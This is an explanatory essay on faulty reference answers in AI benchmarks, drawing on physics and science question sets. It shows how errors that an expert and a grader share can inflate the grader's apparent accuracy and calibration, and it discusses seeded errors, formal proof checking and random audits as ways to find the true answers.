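*GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023) is an early set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field chose the reference answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Experts can therefore make mistakes in their own field and recognise them only afterwards, including when they write reference answers.

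Audits have found many faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions meant to test AI systems at the limits of academic knowledge. In a 2025 audit, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, examined the physics questions. They gave an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, up to five attempts at each of the 202 questions that had no images. It never gave an accepted answer to 98 of them. Physics PhD students then reviewed these 98 and reached the following verdicts:

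| Reason the model's answer was marked wrong | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 86 |
| Right answer that the automatic grader rejected | 4 |
| Real error by the model | 8 |

If the reviewers were right, at least 43% of the 202 questions were faulty. One asked for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, yet the reference answer was −√2. The question's writer had derived the correct expression but made an arithmetic error in the last step. After the researchers removed the faulty questions, the model's average score rose from 47% to 79%.

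The reviewers often disagreed, though. Two of them reviewed 84 of the 98 questions, and they chose different explanations for 24, or 29%. In 13 of these cases, one reviewer blamed the model and the other blamed the question or its reference answer. A third review settled every dispute, but those 13 cases outnumbered the eight model errors in the final count. The reviewers had also seen an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which could have led two of them to make the same mistake.

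Ansari and colleagues did not review the 104 questions that the model had apparently got right. Their audit could therefore find correct answers that were marked wrong because of a faulty reference answer, but not wrong answers that were marked right for the same reason.

The researchers took a more thorough approach to CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids. A single expert reviewed each question, whether or not the model had got it right. The researchers asked the experts to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. The experts found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, counting both missing necessary assumptions and wrong reference answers.

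### Experts who had missed their own errors

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of experts approving their own faulty work. It contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from physicists, each with a solution and a final answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI.

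The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts who had contributed those problems, whose own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. Once the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

We don't know how sure the experts were of their solutions, but they submitted them as the standard for judging other answers. They were working in their own specialities, on problems they had chosen themselves. They found the errors only after a disagreement gave them a reason to look again.

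If an AI agent had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have matched the reference and nobody would have had that reason. A shared mistake is less likely with hard-to-guess numerical answers than with multiple-choice questions. It could still happen if both relied on the same faulty formula in the literature, or if the expert had used AI to solve the problem, as some did.

### How reference errors hide missed errors

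A reference answer is often an expert's judgment that a solution has no errors. If that expert missed an error, a grader who misses the same error will appear to be right. Studies that treat expert consensus as the truth, as in pathology, have the same problem.

Suppose a grader checks 1,000 proofs, 300 of which are flawed. She finds 240 of the flawed ones, misses the other 60, and never rejects a sound proof. The reference verdicts come from another expert, who also misses 60. The table shows how the grader's results would change with the number of flawed proofs that both of them miss.

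| Flawed proofs both miss | Grader's real misses | Misses counted | Apparent detection rate | Real errors counted as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (as expected by chance) | 60 | 48 | 80% | 48 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 87.5% | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The count of errors she missed is too low in every row, even where her apparent detection rate is correct. In the first two rows, she also loses credit for finding errors that the other expert overlooked.

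Shared misses also make her confidence look better. In the middle row, she passes 760 proofs, of which 700 are sound, so she is right 92% of the time. Judged against the reference verdicts, she is right on 730, or 96%. If she says she is 96% sure of each pass, she will look perfectly calibrated although she is overconfident by four points. Her discrimination may also look too good, because she is likely to be confident when she passes proofs with errors convincing enough to fool two experts, and those passes will count as right.

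Errors in the reference verdicts also limit how accurate any other grader can appear. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with the human judges' verdicts on 89.3% of proofs, about as often as the judges agreed with one another. If 5% of the judges' verdicts are wrong, even a perfect grader would agree with them only 95% of the time. As AI graders improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors by the human judges.

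### Finding the truth another way

Seeded errors avoid this problem because the researcher knows where they are. She could reverse an inequality or remove a necessary condition in a sound proof and see whether graders notice. She could then compare their confidence when they miss the error with their confidence when they correctly pass the original proof.

But the errors people plant may not resemble the ones AI systems make. For example, one model in the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited the same 2004 geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry. It seemed to do this when it could not solve a problem. Few people would think to plant an error like that. The researcher also has to be sure that the original proof is correct, or a grader who reports a real error in it will appear to have raised a false alarm.

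Machine-checked proofs can provide much of that assurance. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In 2025, such checking was little help with most AI-written proofs. The best formal system that Dekoninck and colleagues considered solved fewer than 19% of a set of undergraduate competition problems, while the best model writing in ordinary language solved about 83% of the ones they graded. AI systems have since become much better at formal proof. Chandra and colleagues note that in September 2026 OpenAI released a formal proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

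The weakness of this method is that the formal proof may not match the text that the grader read. A mistake in translating the theorem into the proof assistant's language can leave it checking a different claim. Whoever translates the proof may also repair a gap without mentioning it, and a grader who had rejected the original because of that gap would then look wrong. A failed translation is only weak evidence of an error, since the proof may be sound but hard to formalise. In physics, a proof assistant can check the mathematics but not whether the equations describe the situation in the question.

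Later corrections, such as those to the physicists' solutions, concern errors that experts really made and require no planted errors or translation. But people mainly look for errors where something already seems wrong, so errors that everyone shares can go unnoticed. The correction may also be wrong, as the disputes among Ansari's reviewers suggest.

Random audits, like the editor's checks of passes made with confidence, could catch some of the shared errors. Ansari and colleagues could have audited a sample of the 104 physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to get right.
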